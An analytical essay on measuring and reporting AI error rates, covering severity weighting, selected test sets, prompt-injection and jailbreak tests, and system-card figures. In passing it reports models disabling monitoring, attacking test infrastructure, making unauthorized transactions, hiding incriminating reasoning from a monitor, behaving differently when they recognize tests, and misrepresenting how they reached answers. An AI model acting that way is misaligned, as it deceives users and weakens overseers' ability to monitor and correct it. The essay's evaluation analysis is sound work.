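Two language models graded each answer, and no model graded its own answers. If the two scores were within one point, Wang used the average. Otherwise a third model scored the answer and Wang took the middle score. Three human experts also scored 519 answers from 15 of the models. The experts' averaged scores were much more reliable than the model graders' scores (0.85 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect), but the two sets of scores ranked the 15 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. This is useful evidence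 about the ranking, but about 35 answers per model is very few for studying rare errors.

The model graders were too harsh. An expert reviewed 340 answers that the graders had scored 2 and found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. In a pilot with 100 answers, the graders caught every answer that a human scored 3 or higher, but only 22 percent of the answers they scored that high deserved it. These false alarms inflated the count of high-scoring answers, as they do with any rare failure.

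To describe the tail, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with severity *m* or higher, then

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*.

The constant *a* reflects the total number of errors, and the slope *b* describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. With a slope of 1, the number of errors falls to a tenth with each additional point of severity. A lower slope means a larger share of errors is severe.

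Wang's main result is that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. Wang says this count comes from "human-consensus" scores for 186,521 answers, but describes human ratings of only a few hundred. With the model graders alone, the count is 31, roughly a quarter of the 120 or so pairs that were close enough in accuracy to qualify, judging from the published error rates.

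The paper's leading example is a pair of models with almost identical error rates, DeepSeek-V3.2 with a slope of 0.655 and Ministral-14B with a slope of 1.122. DeepSeek should therefore have the more dangerous errors. Wang's own counts, from an earlier run with 4,000 questions, do not bear this out:

| Errors per million questions | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Any severity | 587,000 | 586,000 |
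| 1.5 or higher | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2 or higher | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 or higher | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or higher | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or higher | 501 | 752 |

Each model made about 17 errors of severity 3 or higher, and Ministral made more errors than DeepSeek at most of the other levels. The slopes are misleading because they appear to cover different parts of the severity scale. In the full run, Wang's software fitted DeepSeek's slope to all errors from 0.5 upward, but Ministral's only to errors from 2.5 upward. In the smaller run, Wang fitted Ministral's slope from 0.5 upward and got 0.534, which is lower than DeepSeek's.

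Some of the robustness checks are reassuring. With any one field left out, 25 to 41 pairs still differ, so no single field produces the result. Wang also compared the number of errors of severity 3 or higher without fitting a slope, and found significant differences in 58 pairs with similar accuracy. This is better evidence than the slopes that the severity of errors can differ even when accuracy is similar.

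The results also depend on how errors are graded and where the slopes start. Using only the first grader's scores leaves 7 pairs, while using the lower of the two scores gives 58. If every slope starts at severity 3, only 2 pairs remain, perhaps because so few errors are that severe. When the nine severity levels are merged into five, the ranking of models by slope has a correlation of only 0.16 with the original, and in the pilot the human rater could reliably tell only six levels apart. The finding that larger models have heavier tails reverses when all slopes start at 1.5.

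The second grader often failed on the smaller models' answers, and none of these checks fixes that problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, only 95 of 4,000 answers received two scores. Averaging two scores pulls extreme ones toward the middle, so a model whose answers mostly received one score may appear to make more severe errors than it does. Phi-3.5-mini's measured error rate also rose from 28.5 percent in the smaller run to 49.7 percent in the full one, while most larger models' rates barely changed.

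Wang writes that models with matched accuracy differ by an order of magnitude in catastrophic errors, which the paper defines as severity 3 or higher. In the published counts, the largest such difference is about 3.5-fold, between two small models. That would still matter to a buyer, but it needs to be confirmed with complete grading.

### OpenAI's scale for coding agents

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a severity scale from 0 to 4 for the behavior of its coding agents, which write software and run commands for a user. Most flagged behavior is low severity, such as overstating success. Level 3 covers "behavior that a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 applies only when the behavior appears to be part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's intentions.

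The top level therefore depends on apparent intent, not damage. An agent that carelessly deleted a company's only copy of its records would be at level 3, along with one that read a password it didn't need. Estimating harm would require dividing level 3 further.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 54,218 past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Both models continued the same tasks in a simulation, and a monitoring model graded what they did:

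| Flags | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks | −30% |
| Level 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) | −53% |

Neither model received a level 4 flag. The drop in level 3 flags is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain because there were so few flags. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30 and 69 percent. Sol was also a high baseline, since OpenAI had found that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did.

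The monitor relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the reduction could reflect misbehavior that the monitor missed. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of tasks, against 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those tasks, the reduction was still about 57 percent. That makes test awareness a less likely explanation, at least where the model wrote it down, but the monitor could still have missed misbehavior because Astra's reasoning was less revealing.

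A single rate for all flags would have improved by about 30 percent but would have barely reflected level 3, which accounted for fewer than 1 in 100 flags for either model.

### Choosing the weights

Severity weights are value judgments, and a company that sets its own can choose the ones that flatter its product. Translation offers several sets to choose from. Freitag and colleagues cite an older MQM recommendation of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 1, 5 and 10. The multipliers in the European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) are 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30. Suppose that one translation has a single critical error and another has four major ones:

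| Weights (minor, major, critical) | One critical error | Four major errors | Better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 25 (MQM default) | 25 | 20 | Four major errors |
| 1, 10, 100 (older MQM) | 100 | 40 | Four major errors |
| 1, 3, 30 (European Parliament) | 30 | 12 | Four major errors |
| 1, 5, 10 (the 2024 study) | 10 | 20 | One critical error |

A vendor that knew which kinds of error its product made could pick the row it preferred. Smartling's *What is MQM* explains how customers of its translation platform can already change the severity weights or exclude types of error from the score, although the excluded errors still appear in a separate report. This flexibility is reasonable because a legal contract and a product slogan need different standards.

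The weights used in research aren't neutral either. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The 2024 study also compared several sets of weights by how stable the results were. Stability is useful in a score, but it is unrelated to how much harm an error does.

Defenders of weighting can reply that an unweighted average has weights too, all of them equal. This is correct, and it is a strong reply for products that can injure people, since hardly anyone thinks a wrong dose is as bad as a misspelled name. But it does not justify any particular set of unequal weights. Equal weights also have the practical advantage that a vendor cannot adjust them after seeing the results, although it can still adjust what counts as an error.

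The European Parliament, as the buyer, sets the error weights itself so that vendors can't tune them. In a sample of 1,500 characters, one critical error of ordinary weight takes off 100 points, which reduces a perfect mark to zero, while a minor error takes off about three. The weights are still a matter of judgment. Having the buyer set them works less well for a consumer product, which has millions of buyers with different needs and often affects people who did not buy it.

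A company could instead publish the number of errors in each severity class and leave the weighting to readers. In the translation example, a reader would only have to decide whether a critical error is more than four times as bad as a major one. Often readers can compare products without choosing any weights. If one product has no more errors than another when counting those at or above each severity level, it is at least as good under any weights that rise with severity. DeepSeek-V3.2 meets this test against Ministral-14B in Wang's table, apart from differences too small to matter, even though its slope makes it look worse. Astra had fewer flags than Sol in both of OpenAI's groups, so no choice of weights for the two groups could reverse that comparison. In the data from Freitag and colleagues, ranking the systems by major errors alone gave almost the same order as the full weighted score.

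Counts by class are harder to manipulate than a weighted score, but a vendor could still move the boundaries. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) grades errors from 1 to 4 and treats 1 and 2 as minor and 3 and 4 as major. If the line moved down by one point, grade 2 errors, which alter the wording but leave the message mostly clear, would all count as major. A vendor could also publish only its most flattering class, as Pieces Technologies did with its "severe hallucination rate". Readers would need the counts and definitions for all classes, and some examples near each boundary.

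They would also need the number of cases checked, because the most severe classes will often be empty. Neither DeepSeek-V3.2 nor Ministral-14B gave a severity-4 answer in Wang's run of about 4,000 questions. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 750 such answers per million.

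## Tests built from difficult and hostile inputs

Severe errors are rare, so a random sample of traffic contains few of them. Developers therefore also test on inputs chosen to be difficult or hostile. These tests find far more errors per case checked, but their error rates overstate how common errors are in ordinary traffic.

If someone made a test from the 13,700 queries that the assistant in the invented log got wrong, the assistant would score zero on it. A new version that got half of these queries right and made no new mistakes would score 50 percent on the test and 99.3 percent on the full log.

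### How developers choose the inputs

A widely used example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Human annotators wrote questions with a single indisputable answer, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered it incorrectly. A second annotator then answered each remaining question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the two annotators agreed. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, the researchers estimated that about 3 percent of the set was still faulty, for instance because of ambiguous questions.

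Requiring at least one wrong answer from the four models removes most easy questions. If the models were equally good and their errors independent, a question that each gets right 95 percent of the time would be kept only 18.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), compared with 94 percent for a question that each gets right half the time. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, got 38.2 percent of the final set right. Calculating its accuracy on all the questions the annotators wrote would require knowing how many they discarded. Even that figure would not describe ordinary use, since annotators looking for hard questions don't ask what users ask. The same caution applies to outside auditors' use of SimpleQA to test Google's AI Overviews.

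OpenAI also builds test sets from its own traffic and reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. One group of tests, the Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, because those models had scored almost perfectly on earlier tests. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic", and it repeats the warning in the GPT-6 Astra card.

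Failure rates can be much higher on difficult prompts than in ordinary traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol gave disallowed answers to 5.2 percent of the challenging prompts about sexual content, while OpenAI forecast that such answers would make up about 0.07 percent of the model's conversation turns in ordinary traffic. The forecast's denominator includes conversations about everything, not only difficult ones about sex.

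Some of these sets also seem to be small. OpenAI's table of scores omits the number of conversations in each category, but every score for gore is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests a set of 65. Sol's score of 70.8 percent would then be 46 acceptable answers, and GPT-5.5's 80 percent would be 52. The extremism scores are all multiples of 1/53. Three older models scored perfectly in that category, but by the rule of three, 53 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 percent on prompts of this kind.

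OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks on the model alone, without the filters and other safeguards the product uses, so the results can make the product look worse than it is. In a separate set of simulated workplace tasks, which OpenAI designed to induce mistakes, Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38 percent. The rate fell to 7.4 percent when the model received instructions about when to ask the user for approval, as it does by default in the product.

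Another set consists of ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI counts how many of a new model's responses contain any error and how many repeat the error the user reported. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it expects error rates on these conversations to be "much higher than the true error rates in production". The set is also unrepresentative because it includes only conversations in which a user noticed an error. Potts and Sudhof found that users let most failures pass without comment, so the set probably contains too few of the errors that users tend to believe.

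### Declining to answer

A model that declines a SimpleQA question gets neither a right nor a wrong mark. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models, both now superseded, that used this option very differently. The last column divides right answers by the number of questions the model attempted:

| Model (2025 results) | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right among attempted |
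|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24.2% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate over all questions, but GPT-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers and is almost twice as accurate on the questions each model attempted. OpenAI argues that models learn to guess when leaderboards count only right answers. For example, a model that guesses someone's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" always earns none.

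Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by answering only the easiest questions. Wei and colleagues therefore combine the two measures in an F-score, an average that stays close to the lower of them. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 29.7 and o4-mini 24.1. But models with similar F-scores can differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly. In the 2024 results from Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku scored 8.2 and GPT-4o-mini 8.6. Haiku declined three quarters of the questions and answered 19.6 percent wrongly, while GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5 percent wrongly.

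They also describe a score that gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer and −*p* for a wrong answer. With *p* = 9, a model must be right on more than 90 percent of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did. The penalty weights wrong answers by severity, and choosing its size is again a judgment. That choice hardly affects the ranking of the two models in the table, because GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher with any penalty above 0.04 points.

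Declining to answer can also harm users, but this score doesn't penalize it. A nurse who needs a dose at once may lose much more when the model declines than a student who wants a date for an essay. The 52 percent figure doesn't show how often GPT-5-thinking-mini declined in ordinary use, because the annotators had filtered out most of the questions that were easy for models.

### One attempt or fifteen

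When an AI agent reads a web page or an email, it may come across instructions that a third party has planted there to misdirect it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI published two results for Astra:

| Test | Unit of count | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | Share of hostile instructions resisted, per query | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Gray Swan's test | Share of scenarios with a successful attack within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

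Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, used 1,810 attacks selected from its own collection. OpenAI's internal test used different attacks, so the two results are not directly comparable. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker from the same program as its internal test, which may have made that test easier for the model.

Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. If every hostile instruction had the same independent 0.21 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 3.1 percent of the time in 15 attempts and 88 percent of the time in 1,000. An 8.5 percent success rate over 15 such attempts corresponds to 0.59 percent per attempt, which a company could describe as "99.4 percent resistant".

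Real attempts are not independent, however. Some evidence comes from SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. According to OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 96 percent within four, so it must have failed some tasks almost every time. If attacks behave the same way, succeeding almost every time in some scenarios and never in others, further attempts add little. An 8.5 percent rate over 15 attempts could therefore reflect an average single-attempt rate anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Readers also need the single-attempt rate to tell these cases apart, and OpenAI's chart includes it.

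Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. When OpenAI tests a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its refusals, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI points out in the GPT-5.6 card that the grader must also be right every time. If a grader wrongly flagged 1 percent of safe answers, a model that never gave unsafe help would still fail 63 percent of tests with 100 attempts.

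For security, the rate over many attempts usually matters more, because an attacker who fails can try again. A user's risk also depends on how often attackers target people like them, which neither test measures.

### A published rate that changed twice

The announcement of Astra on September 3, 2026, included the model's score on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page:

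| Time | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. (US Eastern) | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. It said it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of how the models people can use perform. The explanation is plausible, but noise of that size matters much more for a low error rate than for a score near 50 percent. Here the change halved Astra's rate and, for a while, made Sol's rate 4.7 times Astra's instead of 2.9 times.

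Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted the number of test items. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether chance explains the change. If the test had 100 items, the margin of error on 4.2 percent would be about ±3.9 percentage points, so the difference between 2 and 4.2 percent could be chance. With 10,000 items, the margin would be about ±0.4 points, and a difference in the model or its settings would be a more likely cause.

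Settings can change a score considerably. OpenAI states under its results that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much a model reasons before it answers. Each score therefore reflects the model's best setting on that test, which may differ from the setting a customer uses. One test measured how often a model given a very hard security task attacked the test's own infrastructure instead. Sol did so in 48.2 percent of cases according to the announcement and 55.4 percent at maximum effort according to the system card, probably because the announcement used a more favorable setting. Forlini reports that Sol's score on another security test rose from 5.5 to 11.5 percent because OpenAI had used a reasoning level that it did not sell.

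Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch because the model and the test settings are still changing. He would like companies that revise a score to say what changed about the test.

OpenAI's announcement also does not make clear what the 4.2 percent measures. It describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own abilities. That ratio fits 12.2 and 4.2 percent, so the benchmark may be this test. If it is, the rate measures how often Astra misstates its own abilities, not the share of wrong facts in its answers.

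### What "52.5 percent fewer" leaves out

Companies often publish the change between two versions instead of either version's rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, says that on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, the model made "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. The text gives no error rate for either model, and many pairs of rates fit:

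| Assumed rate for GPT-5.3 Instant | Implied rate for GPT-5.5 Instant | Wrong claims avoided per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19% | 210 |
| 10% | 4.75% | 52.5 |
| 1% | 0.475% | 5.25 |

A doctor could hardly use a model in the first row, while one in the last might be useful with some checking. The same announcement reports a 37.3 percent reduction on conversations that users had flagged. That smaller percentage could still mean more avoided errors per 1,000 claims if the flagged conversations started with a higher error rate.

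OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind these claims. The high-stakes set consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and a language model with web access checks the answers. OpenAI charts the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim, so the card gives error rates that the announcement's text leaves out. But OpenAI warns that the values "do not reflect production prevalence", so they measure only how often the models fail on prompts chosen for their difficulty.

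The size of a relative improvement can also depend on whether one counts claims or responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on flagged conversations, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

Suppose, for example, that an old model makes ten claims per response and gets 5 percent of them wrong, independently of each other. About 40 percent of its responses will contain an error. If a new model gets 23 percent fewer claims wrong but makes a quarter more of them, that share falls only to about 39 percent. This assumes that "23 percent more likely to be correct" means 23 percent fewer wrong claims. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that at most 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims on this set were correct,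 which is also possible given how OpenAI selected the set.

### Comparing versions and estimating frequency

Selected test sets are most useful for comparing versions, but a set made from one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. In the Astra card, for example, OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and Sol on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts are expected because the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models".

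Some of the disadvantage is bad luck. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of getting each question wrong. If someone collects its errors and asks those questions again, the unchanged model will get about 90 percent of them right. A developer who compared a new model's answers with the old model's original ones could mistake this for progress. OpenAI avoids this by rerunning the older models on the same set, but the set still contains their persistent weaknesses and may miss weaknesses that only the new model has.

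The scores being compared also have to come from a single round of testing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 95.9 percent on challenging prompts about self-harm in April 2026 and 91.7 percent in July, so the reported failure rate about doubled. The company says that its comparison scores come from the latest version of each older model, and it warns against comparing scores across cards because policies, graders and test data change. In the April card, GPT-5.5 scored worse than its predecessor on hate, which OpenAI traced to a grader problem with requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

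With these precautions, a large difference on a difficult set is good evidence that one version handles that kind of input better. A confirmed failure proves that the failure can happen, but a test with no failures proves much less. Astra never attacked the infrastructure in the security test where Sol did so about half the time, but OpenAI cautions that this does not show Astra would respect every such boundary in real use.

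None of this measures how often users encounter a failure. In one case, OpenAI converts a result from a selected set into an estimate for ordinary use. Its test of whether ChatGPT answers men and women differently uses more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers these prompts ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic and divides the result by ten, which gives 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The factor may be reasonable for the older model, but a newer model could have improved more or less on these prompts than on others. To check the factor, OpenAI would have to measure bias in ordinary traffic, which would give the rate directly.

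## Companies' measurements on their own traffic

A company can grade a random sample of its product's answers and report the share that failed, without needing a conversion factor. This is the most direct evidence of how often users encounter a failure. The sample is automatically query-weighted, and it includes requests that no test writer would have thought of. Usually only the company can draw such a sample, because it holds the conversations.

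Models also often recognize artificial tests, a problem that using real traffic reduces. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test or from ordinary use. It labeled 99 to 100 percent of the conversations from six groups of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

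A company can also compare two versions on live traffic by giving each to different users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes early trials that did this, with graders checking random samples of answers for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The sycophancy score fell by a similar 64 percent on a fixed set of test conversations. For live traffic, OpenAI reports only the relative change, not how often either model's answers were sycophantic.

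### Claims, answers and major errors

The same card has factual error rates for four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search switched on. GPT-5-main was the successor to GPT-4o, and GPT-5-thinking was the successor to o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI charts three quantities:

| Model (August 2025) | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
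|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The error rate for claims includes both minor and major errors, while the error rate for answers includes only major ones. OpenAI could have advertised that 87.3 percent of o3's claims were correct or that 78 percent of its answers had no major error. For GPT-5-thinking, the two figures are nearly the same, at 95.5 and 95.2 percent.

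The table implies that o3 made roughly 8.8 claims per answer, of which 1.1 were wrong. If those errors had been independent, about 70 percent of its answers would have contained at least one error, major or minor. Only 22 percent actually contained a major error. Either most of the errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few answers, and the published rates fit both. The share of answers with any error would help distinguish between the two explanations.

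Counting errors per claim or per answer can change which model looks better. o3 had a slightly lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o but a higher share of answers with a major error. It also made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to go wrong. Both differences in error rates are small enough that chance could explain them.

A language model with web access did the grading, and people who checked its verdicts on individual claims agreed with 75 percent of them. OpenAI found that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. This is reassuring about how often the grader misses errors, but we can't tell from the agreement rate alone how often it flagged correct claims. The checked claims were probably also unusually hard to judge, because people disagreed with the grader on 25 percent of them. In a typical sample, if the grader flagged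 4.5 percent of claims and people flagged fewer, the two could disagree on at most 9 percent.

### Two figures for GPT-5.2

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the same two measures to GPT-5.2. Aigazine, a news site, gives the values from the card:

| Model (December 2025) | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
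| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These rates are not comparable with the August ones. GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tables, and between them its share of wrong claims fell by three quarters while its share of answers with a major error rose by half. A change in the model alone probably would not cause both. A grader that divided answers into more and smaller claims could lower the share of wrong claims without lowering the share of answers with a major error, and the prompts may have changed too.

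OpenAI's release announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), reports that 93.9 percent of GPT-5.2's answers in ChatGPT are "without errors" when the model can search the web, and 88 percent when it can't. For GPT-5.1 with search, it reports 91.2 percent, which leaves 8.8 percent with errors, the same share that the table lists as having a *major* error. "Without errors" therefore probably means "without a major error", and some of the 93.9 percent may contain minor ones. The error rates for GPT-5.2 differ slightly (6.1 percent in the announcement, 5.8 in the table), perhaps because OpenAI used the highest reasoning setting for the announcement.

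Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported the 5.8 percent as a "hallucination rate" without naming a unit. Readers of that report would think the model is wrong about one time in 17, while readers who saw only the claim rate would think one time in 125. OpenAI explains in a note to its announcement that claim-level rates are far lower because most answers contain many claims.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. OpenAI announced that answers with errors were 30 percent less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. Aigazine's figures show a reduction of about a fifth compared with GPT-5. In the card, OpenAI compares GPT-5.2 with its predecessors more modestly, calling it "on par with (or slightly better)."

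The card also gives results by topic. With search, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays and current events. Medicine is not among these five topics. The rates are presumably per claim, since the overall rate per answer is several times higher.

Another result in the card is a real example of an average improving while one kind of failure gets worse. OpenAI measured deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or what it did. On traffic from pre-release trials the rate fell from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2. But when OpenAI asked questions about an image and left the image out, GPT-5.2 was much more likely to answer anyway:

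| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Difficult prompts from production | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI traced part of the increase to prompts with instructions such as "Only output an integer", which left the model no permitted way to say that the image was missing. A program that extracts numbers from scanned forms might well use such an instruction. If few users give instructions like this, the problem would barely affect the production rate.

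OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, published seven months later, has no factual error rate for ordinary traffic. Its only hallucination test uses conversations in which users had flagged an error.

### Counting silence as success

Checking facts is expensive, so a company may prefer to infer success from what users do next. Suppose the operator of a customer-service bot counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for a person. The bot handles 10,000 conversations and gets 8,000 right. If half the customers who received a wrong answer leave without asking for a person, the operator will report a resolution rate of 90 percent, although the bot was right 80 percent of the time. Half is a plausible share, since Potts and Sudhof found that users gave no overt sign of trouble in 50 percent of the failures in longer ChatGPT conversations.

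The hidden failures may also be worse than the visible ones. A customer who receives nonsense will probably complain, but one told that the refund deadline is 60 days, when it is 30, has no reason to object until the money is lost. Customers who give up in frustration count as successes too, so the operator could raise the figure by making it harder to reach a person. To correct the figure, the operator could check a random sample of the silent conversations against its own policies.

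### Forecasting failures from past conversations

A company can only measure a production rate once people are using the product. To estimate it earlier, Williams and colleagues replay old conversations with a new model, a method they call deployment simulation:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message.
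2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions counts each known kind of misbehavior. Its share of the answers is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader counts the same misbehavior in real traffic, and the team compares the two rates.

They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or advice on self-harm, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search.

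The definitions are narrow. "Fabricated facts", for example, covers only cases where the model's reasoning indicates that what it tells the user is untrue. GPT-5.2 did this in 268 of every 100,000 answers, whereas in Aigazine's figures 5,800 of every 100,000 answers had a major factual error. Honest mistakes probably account for much of the difference, and they can mislead a user just as badly.

When the rate of some harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between two models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), its most favorable result. OpenAI's challenging prompts, taken from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13 (54 percent).

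That comparison covers only rates that changed by a factor of 1.5, and nobody knows before a release which ones will. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses among the large changes concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. The simulation's one miss among the large changes was in sexual content, which became 67 percent more common with GPT-5.2 after both methods had predicted a fall.

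Forecast and actual rates, compared on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this rough order right will correlate well. In the published data for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, and the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, have a correlation of 0.87 with them.

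Williams and colleagues preregistered the prediction that their forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes, but the forecasts did not. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. It did best where a warning would be most useful, coming closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in only 3 of the other 9. The team improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the outcomes.

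OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. It had predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, but the behavior became three times as common.

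The main cause seems to have been that the simulated environment did not match the real one closely enough. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 with its own past conversations, much of the error remained, so a change in what users asked could not explain it. They estimate that with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had found no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed the method by then, but after a 21-fold underestimate this result needs confirmation from real traffic.

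For harmful content, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in 8 of 11 categories and too high in 2. Overestimates would be less worrying. The comparison also uses the same grader before and after the release, so if the grader wrongly flags the same harmless answers both times, the forecast will match the outcome and both will be wrong. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare misbehavior.

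### One model, two very different rates

Williams and colleagues also published rates on the challenging prompts beside the rates in real traffic. For GPT-5.4 they were:

| Harmful content | Unsafe answers to challenging prompts | Unsafe answers per 100,000 in production | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
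| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Non-violent crime | 0% | 11.4 | none |
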